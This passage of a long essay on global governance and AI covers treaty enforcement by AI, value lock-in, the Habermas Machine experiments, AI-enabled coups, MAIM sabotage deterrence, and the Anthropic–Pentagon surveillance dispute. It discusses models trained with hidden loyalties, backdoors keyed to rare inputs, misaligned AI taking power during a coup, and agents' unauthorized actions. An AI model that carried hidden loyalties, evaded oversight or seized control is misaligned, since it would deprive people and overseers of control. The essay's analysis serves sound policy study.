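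A treaty can also set a procedure for changing its limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it, so the two governments would have to keep agreeing for as long as the treaty lasted.

AI might speed up the drafting and technical analysis of an agreement, and test a proposed text for loopholes overnight. It can do less to shorten the time governments take to decide whether they want an agreement. Scher and colleagues think enough fear of superintelligence would produce the political will, and they have drafted an agreement in advance so that it would be ready. In 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, the Americans also had a detailed plan ready and fear of the bomb was widespread, but Stalin continued building a Soviet bomb.

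## Institutions run or enforced by AI

Neither Truman nor Stalin could have bound his successors to a treaty on the bomb, even if he signed it sincerely. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Freeing Thucydides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that it can lead to war because a rising state can't guarantee what it will do once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight before then. According to the post, the two states need an enforcer that can detect and punish broken promises, as governments do for private contracts. AI might serve as one if it could follow fixed instructions more reliably, and for longer, than any government.

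### How an institution could outlast its founders

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The values might be democratic voting, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

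The institution would work like this:

1. *Storage.* Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that arose with modern technology, because they wrote down too little of what they thought. An institution could instead store a whole AI system, after the founders had spent a long time explaining to it how their rules apply in difficult cases.
2. *Error correction.* The institution keeps copies in many places and goes by the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting a given piece of data, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.
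3. *Interpretation.* When a new question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored system, gives it the facts and asks for a ruling. It can also give many copies the same evidence in different orders, to find out whether the ruling depends on the presentation.
4. *Enforcement.* Other AI systems do the institution's work, from generating electricity to commanding its forces. Supervising systems test them in simulated emergencies and reset them often, so that experience has little time to change their goals. The institution also watches everyone else closely enough to prevent rival armies and weapons of mass destruction.

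Majority voting removes only the errors that copies make independently. If the founders' explanations left every copy with the same misunderstanding, a thousand copies would agree on the same wrong ruling. The institution could look for such faults by questioning copies at length and examining their internal computations, but Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how well anyone will be able to interpret an AGI. As a last resort, it could halt philosophy, or even technological progress, to avoid questions that might unsettle its values. That would keep the rules stable but cause the permanent stagnation that Bostrom wants to avoid.

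The argument rests on several assumptions:

- AI reliably pursues the goals its builders choose. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the AI needn't be smarter than people or compete with less careful designs.
- No outsider is stronger. The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and the authors make an exception only for alien civilizations.
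- Nobody can bring the institution down by hacking it. They are unsure about this, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralized.
- Close surveillance becomes cheap. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, one AI watcher for everyone's 16 waking hours would cost nearly four times world GDP.

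The price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A decade at the faster rate would bring the watcher's cost down to about $195 per person per year, slightly above Bostrom's $140, but at the slower rate it would still be $9,700. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone this closely.

The assumption about goals looks weakest in 2026, given the unauthorized actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. These failures are good evidence against giving today's systems an army, but they don't refute a claim about what a careful developer could eventually build.

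### A treaty with an AI enforcer

Finnveden and colleagues speculate that rivals could use such technology to solve their commitment problem. They would jointly design an AI system that embodied a compromise between them, then give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. The United States and China, for example, could do this to limit the training of AI models.

| Step | What each side can check | What each side has to trust |
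|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The text, and the system's rulings on thousands of invented cases | Its rulings on cases nobody thought of |
| Building | The code, the training data and the records of training | That the other side's engineers hid no loyalty in them |
| Installing | That the agreed version is running on the first day | That nobody can alter it for decades afterwards |
| Detecting a breach | Accusations against itself | That the system misses nothing on the other side's territory |
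| Ruling | The reasons the system gives | That those reasons actually produced the ruling |
| Sanction | Which forces the system commands | That it will use them against a violator and nobody else |

Joint inspection before the system starts work can miss a great deal. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a system that misbehaves only when it receives the factors of an enormous number. The system could easily check the factors, but testers who couldn't factor the number could never try that input. The proposed defences are to supervise the system closely whenever it meets an unprecedented input, and to read its goals from its internal computations, which nobody can do reliably yet.

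Once the system was running, each government could keep testing it by secretly staging violations on its own territory and counting how many the system caught. A high detection rate would be reassuring, but would not prove that the system worked equally well on the other side's territory.

Verification research deals with only part of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would act as a trusted third party between states, in enclosures strong enough to resist tampering by those states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, but not enforcement.

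A less ambitious design would need no joint army. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state keep its own AI agents, but build them to refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. States act through the people and machines that work for them, so, as *Law-Following AI 3* argues, a state that can't show its agents will comply may find nobody willing to make an agreement with it. However, a government could give the forbidden task to human staff, or to an AI system without the restriction. The design would therefore work best for projects so large or difficult that only the most advanced agents could complete them, provided inspectors could find every such agent.

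### The Habermas Machine

AI could also help people find terms they all accept, while leaving the decision and the enforcement to them. The main experiment used the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 5,734 participants. Small groups in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

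Each participant wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. A ranked-choice count of these predictions selected the best drafts for participants to vote on. Participants then criticized the winning statement, the system produced revised versions in the same way, and the group voted again. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

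Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference for the AI at a modest 56 per cent or just over, where 50 would be a tie. The human mediators were randomly chosen participants, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, so experienced negotiators might have done better.

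Groups were less divided after AI mediation than before. *Habermas Machine*, a summary on LessWrong, says that division didn't fall when participants only read each other's opinions, and that human mediators reduced it about as well as the AI. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, as it produced a statement in seconds while a person needed several minutes. The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

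*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the experiment's limits. The groups had at most five members, who never spoke to each other and so had little chance to build trust. The system combined opinions without checking facts. In a large group, it might win approval with bland statements, and people could not easily tell whether its summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, then combining the groups' statements ten at a time in two further rounds, so that people could inspect every intermediate statement.

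Critics also question the design's aim and the reasons for the approval. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design gives humans a secondary role in their own deliberation. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how it worked and overestimated its objectivity. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study, in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it.

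The experiment is also only weak evidence about treaties. Three of five citizens can outvote the other two, but two governments comparing a pair of drafts can only agree or tie. The voting method can therefore remove drafts that both governments dislike, but it can't choose between one that favours Washington and one that favours Beijing. The participants also didn't have to give up any weapons. They had little to gain by lying about the voting age, whereas a negotiator who admits the least his government would accept may be offered nothing better.

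### Agents that bargain for people

Even with a very fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on participation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. If these agents could also make binding bargains, they might help with Type-2b vulnerabilities, where too many people are involved to negotiate in person.

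Suppose each of 1,000 households can cut its pollution for $100, and each cut is worth 50 cents to every household. If they all cut, each pays $100 and gets $500 in benefits, for a net gain of $400. But no household gains by cutting alone, because it would pay $100 for a benefit of 50 cents.

Agents could solve part of this problem with conditional commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of American states that have promised their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have done the same. The households' agents could likewise agree that nobody has to cut until 900 have joined. Each member would then gain $350. But anyone who stayed out would gain $450, so every agent that bargained hard would try to keep its household among the 100 left out. Requiring all 1,000 to join would remove that incentive but let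 a single household block the deal or demand a bribe. Easier bargaining therefore reduces the need for a government but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to make the holdouts contribute.

The agents would also have to understand the people they represented. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves poorly. Such a person can object to the draft in a discussion, but might not notice losing a little in each of thousands of small automated bargains.

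### Whether the enforcer would be a ruler

The most optimistic claim for AI institutions is that they could supply both the policing and the global governance that the world lacks, without putting anyone in charge. Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, allows for something like this. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) includes among its examples a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost undetectable. A universal moral code could also be a singleton if its followers treated each other so well, and outsiders so badly, that everyone found it worthwhile to join, but the threat of exclusion would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

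An AI enforcer could thus leave people very free. It would still need overwhelming force, because Finnveden and colleagues assume uncontested dominance when they argue for stability. If it could defeat any opponent, only its instructions would stop it from doing more than its founders intended.

Two rivals might try to limit an AI enforcer's power by making it stronger than either of them but weaker than both together. If each has 100 equal units of military force and transfers 40 to the enforcer, it has 80, while each rival keeps 60 and the two together have 120. When the rivals start with equal forces, any transfer between a third and a half of each side's force gives this result. They could hand over the units one at a time so that neither was ever far behind the other, which would avoid the 1946 quarrel over who disarms first.

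Nuclear weapons don't add up this way. A country with 60 warheads may deter an enforcer with 80, because it needs to destroy only a few cities to make punishing it not worthwhile. The founders would have to disarm much further, and the enforcer would then be stronger than the two of them combined. The arrangement would also give no protection to other countries, which would face an 80-unit enforcer they had not helped to design.

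A financial sanction would need no army. Each government could leave a deposit that it would automatically lose if the system detected a breach. For a government that cares only about money, the deposit works if

*d* × *D* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain from cheating. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a deposit of just over $1 trillion would deter cheating worth $900 billion. This might work well for fishing quotas or emissions. But no deposit would deter a government that expected cheating to bring it control of the world, including the bank that held the deposit.

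To fill the policing gap as well as the gap between states, the system would need to watch individuals, and like the Panopticon, it could miss some attackers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that superintelligent AI could make policing harder by discovering a cheap and easily built "doomsday device".

A stable institution could also fail to protect its citizens. Finnveden and colleagues say that pandemics would not threaten an institution run by AI, because computers don't catch diseases. Such an institution might therefore survive for a million years and still let an attacker kill 15 per cent of humanity in the first decade, and Bostrom would not call that world stabilized.

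### Amendment, expiry and authority

An institution that lasted a million years could preserve a mistake for that long. Bostrom points out that bad governments now face competitors and possible invaders, and that their citizens can emigrate or learn from better-run countries. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton. If founders had written their moral views into such a system in 1800, it might still be enforcing slavery.

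Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution can be stable against everything except a few chosen sources of change, such as a democratic vote or further moral reflection. Its founders could also make it secure for only a few decades at first, then extend its life as they became more confident in its rules. These are good answers if the founders want to be corrected, but founders who don't could use the same technology to build an institution with no amendment procedure.

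Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistake but weaken the commitment. If a treaty ends after 30 years and an arsenal takes five years to rebuild, each side has reason to prepare from year 25. If the treaty lapses unless both sides renew it, either can end it by refusing, and the old commitment problem returns. Having it continue until both agree to end it would let either side hold the other to a bad bargain indefinitely. A compromise might be to continue weapons bans by default and let all other rules, which are more likely to become outdated, expire unless both sides renew them.

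Interpreting an ambiguous treaty is difficult to separate from amending it. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a company trains two models just below the limit and then merges them. The system must decide whether the company has broken the rule or found a legal way round it. Founders could ask for its rulings on thousands of such cases before they signed, which would make it more predictable than a human court. But later inventions would raise questions that no founder had considered. If the system ruled on these questions, it would in effect be making law. If it referred them to the two governments, either government could delay an answer it expected to dislike.

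Somebody also has to authorize the system. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* defends grand deals because every party expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. That defense doesn't fit an enforcer that two powers would impose on nearly 200 countries, or on people not yet born. *Freeing Thucydides* offers the American states and the European Union as precedents for governments that built an enforcer over themselves. Such enforcers can treat a member that changes its mind very differently. The EU, which has no army, let Britain leave in 2020, but the American federal government had an army and fought a civil war to keep the eleven states that tried to leave in 1860 and 1861.

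Allowing amendments can keep a treaty based on its members' ongoing consent, but only if the system enforcing it can identify who may consent for each country. After a coup or a disputed election, two people might each claim to speak for the same country. If only one of them wanted to change the treaty, the system would have to decide which was the legitimate leader, and it would have the weapons to make its decision final.

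## One dominant state, company or AI system

Bostrom accepts that a sufficiently dominant superpower could provide the global governance needed to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Such an enforcer would not need anyone's consent. Advanced AI might give a state, a company or an AI system that much power.

A dominant state would still have to find anyone building a weapon from a battery and glass, and that person might live in a country it had never policed. The United States and its allies had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan for twenty years but never stopped the bombings.

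### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as an agency that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open how the agency makes decisions, so his examples vary widely. A democratic singleton could contain as many parties, firms and ways of life as a liberal state does now.

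A dominant superpower might provide all the global governance that Bostrom's hypothesis requires without being a singleton. This might be true of the United States if it could force any country to close a weapons laboratory but couldn't set French taxes. A singleton could form without anyone seizing power, because Bostrom would count all advanced cultures as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values.

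Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence for the final step to a singleton, because the number of sovereign states has risen since 1945. United Nations membership has grown from 51 to 193 in that time. Bostrom also expects AI, better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

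### Coups without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out. He did not do so, and the legislators voted against the decree within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a protection against coups. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the government working, and these people can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did their jobs, a small group could seize power without them.

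If a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model with a 95 per cent chance of obeying replaced them, the copies would probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all of them obey would be about 95 per cent. This uniformity could also protect a country better than human officers do, because if the model reliably refused to help with a coup, every copy would refuse. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and who can retrain it.

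Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. In the most overt one, a head of state replaces officers and civil servants with AI systems built to obey him personally. The replacements might look like ordinary efficiency measures until too few people were left to resist.

Hidden loyalties would let someone outside the government do the same. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies that bought the later systems might not detect it.

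The remaining route to dominance is exclusive access to a model far ahead of everyone else's. A company's leaders could keep such a model to themselves and set millions of copies to work on hacking, propaganda, strategy or new weapons. If the gap is only four months, as Epoch estimates for open-weight models, gaining dominance this way seems hard because the victims could soon get help from comparable models. It would be much easier if automated research suddenly widened the gap.

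A successful coup would change who governs one country but leave relations between countries as anarchic as before. It could lead to world dominance if that country was already far ahead in AI, or if one company had supplied many armies with AI that had the same hidden loyalty. But China and the United States are unlikely to run their forces on each other's models.

The plotters might also lose control of their own coup. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI systems to seize the country, and they couldn't easily have people supervise those systems, since the plan is meant to avoid relying on other people. An AI system that won such a struggle could be a singleton, and would end anarchy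 between states, possibly by killing everyone in them.

Several of the proposed safeguards try to rebuild the old power of refusal:

- AI developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and publish the rules that their models follow.
- Independent auditors should search models for hidden loyalties, and tight security should stop anyone from altering a model secretly.
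- Companies should give several institutions access to their strongest capabilities, and shouldn't let one executive use them without oversight.
- Armed forces should require their AI systems to obey the law, and buy them from more than one supplier so that one corrupted model can't control everything.

These measures would probably help most against a small group acting in secret. They are weaker against a head of state who has the auditors dismissed and the law rewritten. A legislature can insist on such rules while the army still consists mostly of people, but may be unable to enforce them once it does not.

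### A philosopher king

Torres (2019), by contrast, presents a dominant AI as the solution in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*. Torres argues that technology is giving individuals unprecedented means of attack, which undermines both public safety and the state's ability to enforce the law. States that respond with mass surveillance would be relying on the enforcement power they are losing. Torres concludes that the only plausible way out is a "supersingleton", a world order run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract, and that researchers should therefore prioritize controlling such a machine.

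Torres sets out the reasoning more informally in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a world in which a few people can attack almost anyone. Torres borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people load about ten million tiny armed drones into three lorries and send them into New York. If a tenth of the drones found a target, they would kill about a million people.

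If Bostrom's 8,000 attackers worked in groups of three, they could mount about 2,670 attacks of this kind. About 45 per cent of these, or 1,200, would have to succeed to cause devastation. But even at $10 each, ten million drones would cost $100 million, and the manufacturer would notice such a large order. Russell's attack also requires such drones to be as easy to buy as guns, which governments could try to prevent by regulating their manufacture. The premise that individuals can do mass damage is stronger for pathogens, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also warn that AI could lower the barriers to biological attacks.

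The claim that states are losing their power to enforce the law is more doubtful. Torres gives the example of a blackmailer who tricked women and girls into installing spyware. The FBI caught him in California, but he might have escaped if he had been in a country without the will or the means to pursue him. That shows a gap between jurisdictions, which police cooperation could narrow. Inside a capable state, AI has also strengthened the police, as the Chinese data on protest suggest. It is unclear which effect is larger.

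Torres's essay allows that defensive technology might keep ahead of attackers even if the state is weakened, so superintelligence would not be the only remedy. But according to a reply in the online discussion *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, if many countries, companies and individuals are each allowed to build a superintelligence, any one of these systems might be misaligned and invent a cheap weapon that nobody can defend against. The only safe course would then be to disempower all those builders in advance.

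To use invented numbers, if 100 builders each had an independent 1 per cent chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single builder. This is a good argument for having few builders if attack has such an advantage, though the contributor accepts that it doesn't in cryptography. The argument for giving one builder unlimited power is weaker, because a single builder with nobody watching might take more risks.

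Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" and notes that even the much simpler AI used in criminal justice has many problems. The proposal also overlooks how other governments would react while the system was being built. They would have no way of knowing that a rival's philosopher king would be fair to them, so they would have reason to attack it before it was finished.

### Sabotage and catching up

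Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy. They expect this fear to prevent dominance. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would face either subjugation or an AI nobody controlled, so it would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

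Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that AI projects are easy to damage because they need huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, because most laboratories have lax security, and because states could block the supply of AI chips for months or years.

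They also answer several critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. They reply that the gap could widen suddenly in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.7. But if automated researchers made a year's ordinary progress every month, the leader would be 3⁶, or about 730, times ahead by the time the rival reached the leader's starting point six months later. The advantage would probably be smaller in reality, because many experiments need computing time that extra researchers can't supply, but a lead of a few months still doesn't prove that nobody can dominate.

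David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, objects that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If those projections are too long, states would need to agree on earlier limits, which would raise the verification problem again.

The most damaging objection, which Abecassis shares with Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research organization, is that sabotage may not deter. A government that halts its own project loses the project, and so does a government whose project is destroyed. Let *V* be what the government would gain from superintelligence, *K* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If losing the project is the only penalty, trying is worthwhile when

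(1 − *s*) × *V* > *K*

If the prize is worth 100 times the cost of trying for it, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to make the attempt unattractive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government that valued the prize this highly, because the government would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also don't believe a state would persist under these conditions. The first reply is sound, but it shows only that a rival could be slowed down, not that it would choose to stop.

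Critics also complain that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name a recursion as one trigger and argue that some ambiguity is useful. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has used one to take down the American power grid. But a power cut is obvious, whereas a government would have to infer from stolen documents and satellite images that a recursion had begun.

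Stronger security would keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a powerful model, but it would also make the laboratory harder for rivals to sabotage, and they might see the added security as preparation to break out. Under MAIM, states are supposed to avoid protecting projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, which could leave the models less secure against everyone.

If MAIM worked perfectly, it would keep the world semi-anarchic, because each government would judge its rivals' projects and do its own enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it would hold for some years and make states willing to accept inspections. Those inspections would be a step towards global governance, but the sabotage that led to them would not police individuals.

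### The struggle before dominance

Two governments that both expect AI to make one of them dominant have more reason to fight than two that expect a stable balance of power, even if neither has built anything dangerous. The government that is behind may prefer to fight early, as it might against any rising rival. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it had lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Bostrom warns against trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power, though he adds that trying to prevent one can also do harm.

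So the semi-anarchic condition could get worse before it ends. In Bostrom's terms, the struggle for dominance would be a Type-2a vulnerability, and it could also worsen Type-1 dangers. Intelligence services busy with each other would have less time to look for lone attackers, and neither side would want to slow biological research that might help it win.

If the world currently has a 1 per cent chance of devastation each year, and a bid for dominance carries a 20 per cent chance of a devastating war, the world would take about 22 years to accumulate the same risk without the bid. The bid would therefore reduce the total risk only over a longer period, and only if the winner removed most of the yearly risk. If the winner prevented wars between states but couldn't stop the release of a pathogen, the reduction might never make up for the risk of the bid. This rough calculation leaves out how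 the winner would treat everybody else, and the possibility that the bid fails and leaves two hostile survivors.

### One AI project or several

A government that wanted to win such a race might merge its country's AI companies into one national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against this because rivals would probably act before it succeeded. Even a secret compound would be so large that rivals could see it from space and easily guess its purpose.

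Merging five companies would stop them from racing each other, and might let them spend longer on safety tests without losing customers. But it could speed up the international race by pooling their chips and convincing China that the United States was seeking dominance. Which effect is larger depends on which race puts more pressure on developers.

A single project would probably be better at preventing misuse by outsiders. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. A single project would attract more determined spies, but even if they had a 30 per cent chance of success, the risk would be lower. A government project could also decline to sell access to its most dangerous capabilities, but then vaccine designers and software defenders might not get them either.

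The clearest advantage of having several projects rather than one is protection against abuse of power. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the head of any given project would attempt a coup. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 23 per cent. But a plotter who controls the only advanced AI might succeed half the time, while one who faces four comparable systems might succeed one time in twenty. The chance of a successful coup is then 2.5 per cent with one project and about 1 per cent with five. These figures are guesses, and the result could reverse if, for instance, one company pulled far ahead of the other four or their leaders conspired.

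Governments can combine features of both, so the choice is less stark than it looks from these figures. They could set common security rules and shared safety tests for several companies, though thieves would still have more places to try than with a single project. Or they could give several institutions a veto over the use of a single project's models. That would work only if the institutions were independent of each other, which is hard to guarantee when one government appoints all their members.

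### Futures that nobody chooses

If no power ever becomes dominant, competition may also do harm without war or attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture may be a past example. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

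Assadi imagines the same thing happening to digital minds, conscious or decision-making programs that might one day run much of the economy. Those that worked hardest or feared failure most would get more of the work and make more copies of themselves. Traits that brought no economic advantage would gradually disappear, and in an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, these might include consciousness. The process resembles a Type-2b vulnerability because each step benefits whoever takes it, but the result may be a slow loss of value rather than sudden devastation.

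Three conditions could prevent it. A world government might ban the practices that drive the competition, or states might coordinate well enough to ban them together. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. The last condition would leave the semi-anarchic condition largely in place.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, the chance of one is at least

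*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed to appear. Someone who thinks each condition as likely as not gets a minimum of 12.5 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, and wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

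The word "inevitable" is questionable, because many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and have not disappeared, though this may well put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi replies that modern societies can make such choices because they are rich and because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate inefficient habits. The competitive pressure could return if growth and invention eventually stop.

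Assadi also leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad, and warns that trying to prevent one may be intractable or may increase other risks. To stop digital minds from competing, a world government would have to know what was running on every computer that could host one. That might be harder than enforcing the MIRI treaty, which would exempt clusters of up to 16 chips.

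## Who may refuse to run mass surveillance: Anthropic against the Pentagon

Private companies make the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted to use one to watch its population would probably have to buy it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have ruled on the exclusion, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. Whether a vendor or its model may refuse such work matters more as AI replaces soldiers and officials who could have refused orders.

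### How the dispute began

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance while those exclusions were in place.

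In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department now wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin points out, the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security.

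Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then issued two formal exclusions under different laws, which Anthropic received on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say "I think we are very close here".

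### What each side said

Amodei argued partly on technical grounds, saying that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

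Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. That would be a poor arrangement in a missile attack. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

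Anthropic and the Pentagon still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exclusions in the court record.

### Two laws, two results

The outcome differed partly because Congress wrote the two laws differently.

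| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
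| Claim of retaliation for speech | Upheld | Rejected |

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to boycott Anthropic. Lin also found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticizing them. But she said the department could choose any vendor, so her ruling gives Anthropic no right to sell Claude on its own terms.

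The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case, and in September it upheld the exclusion (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

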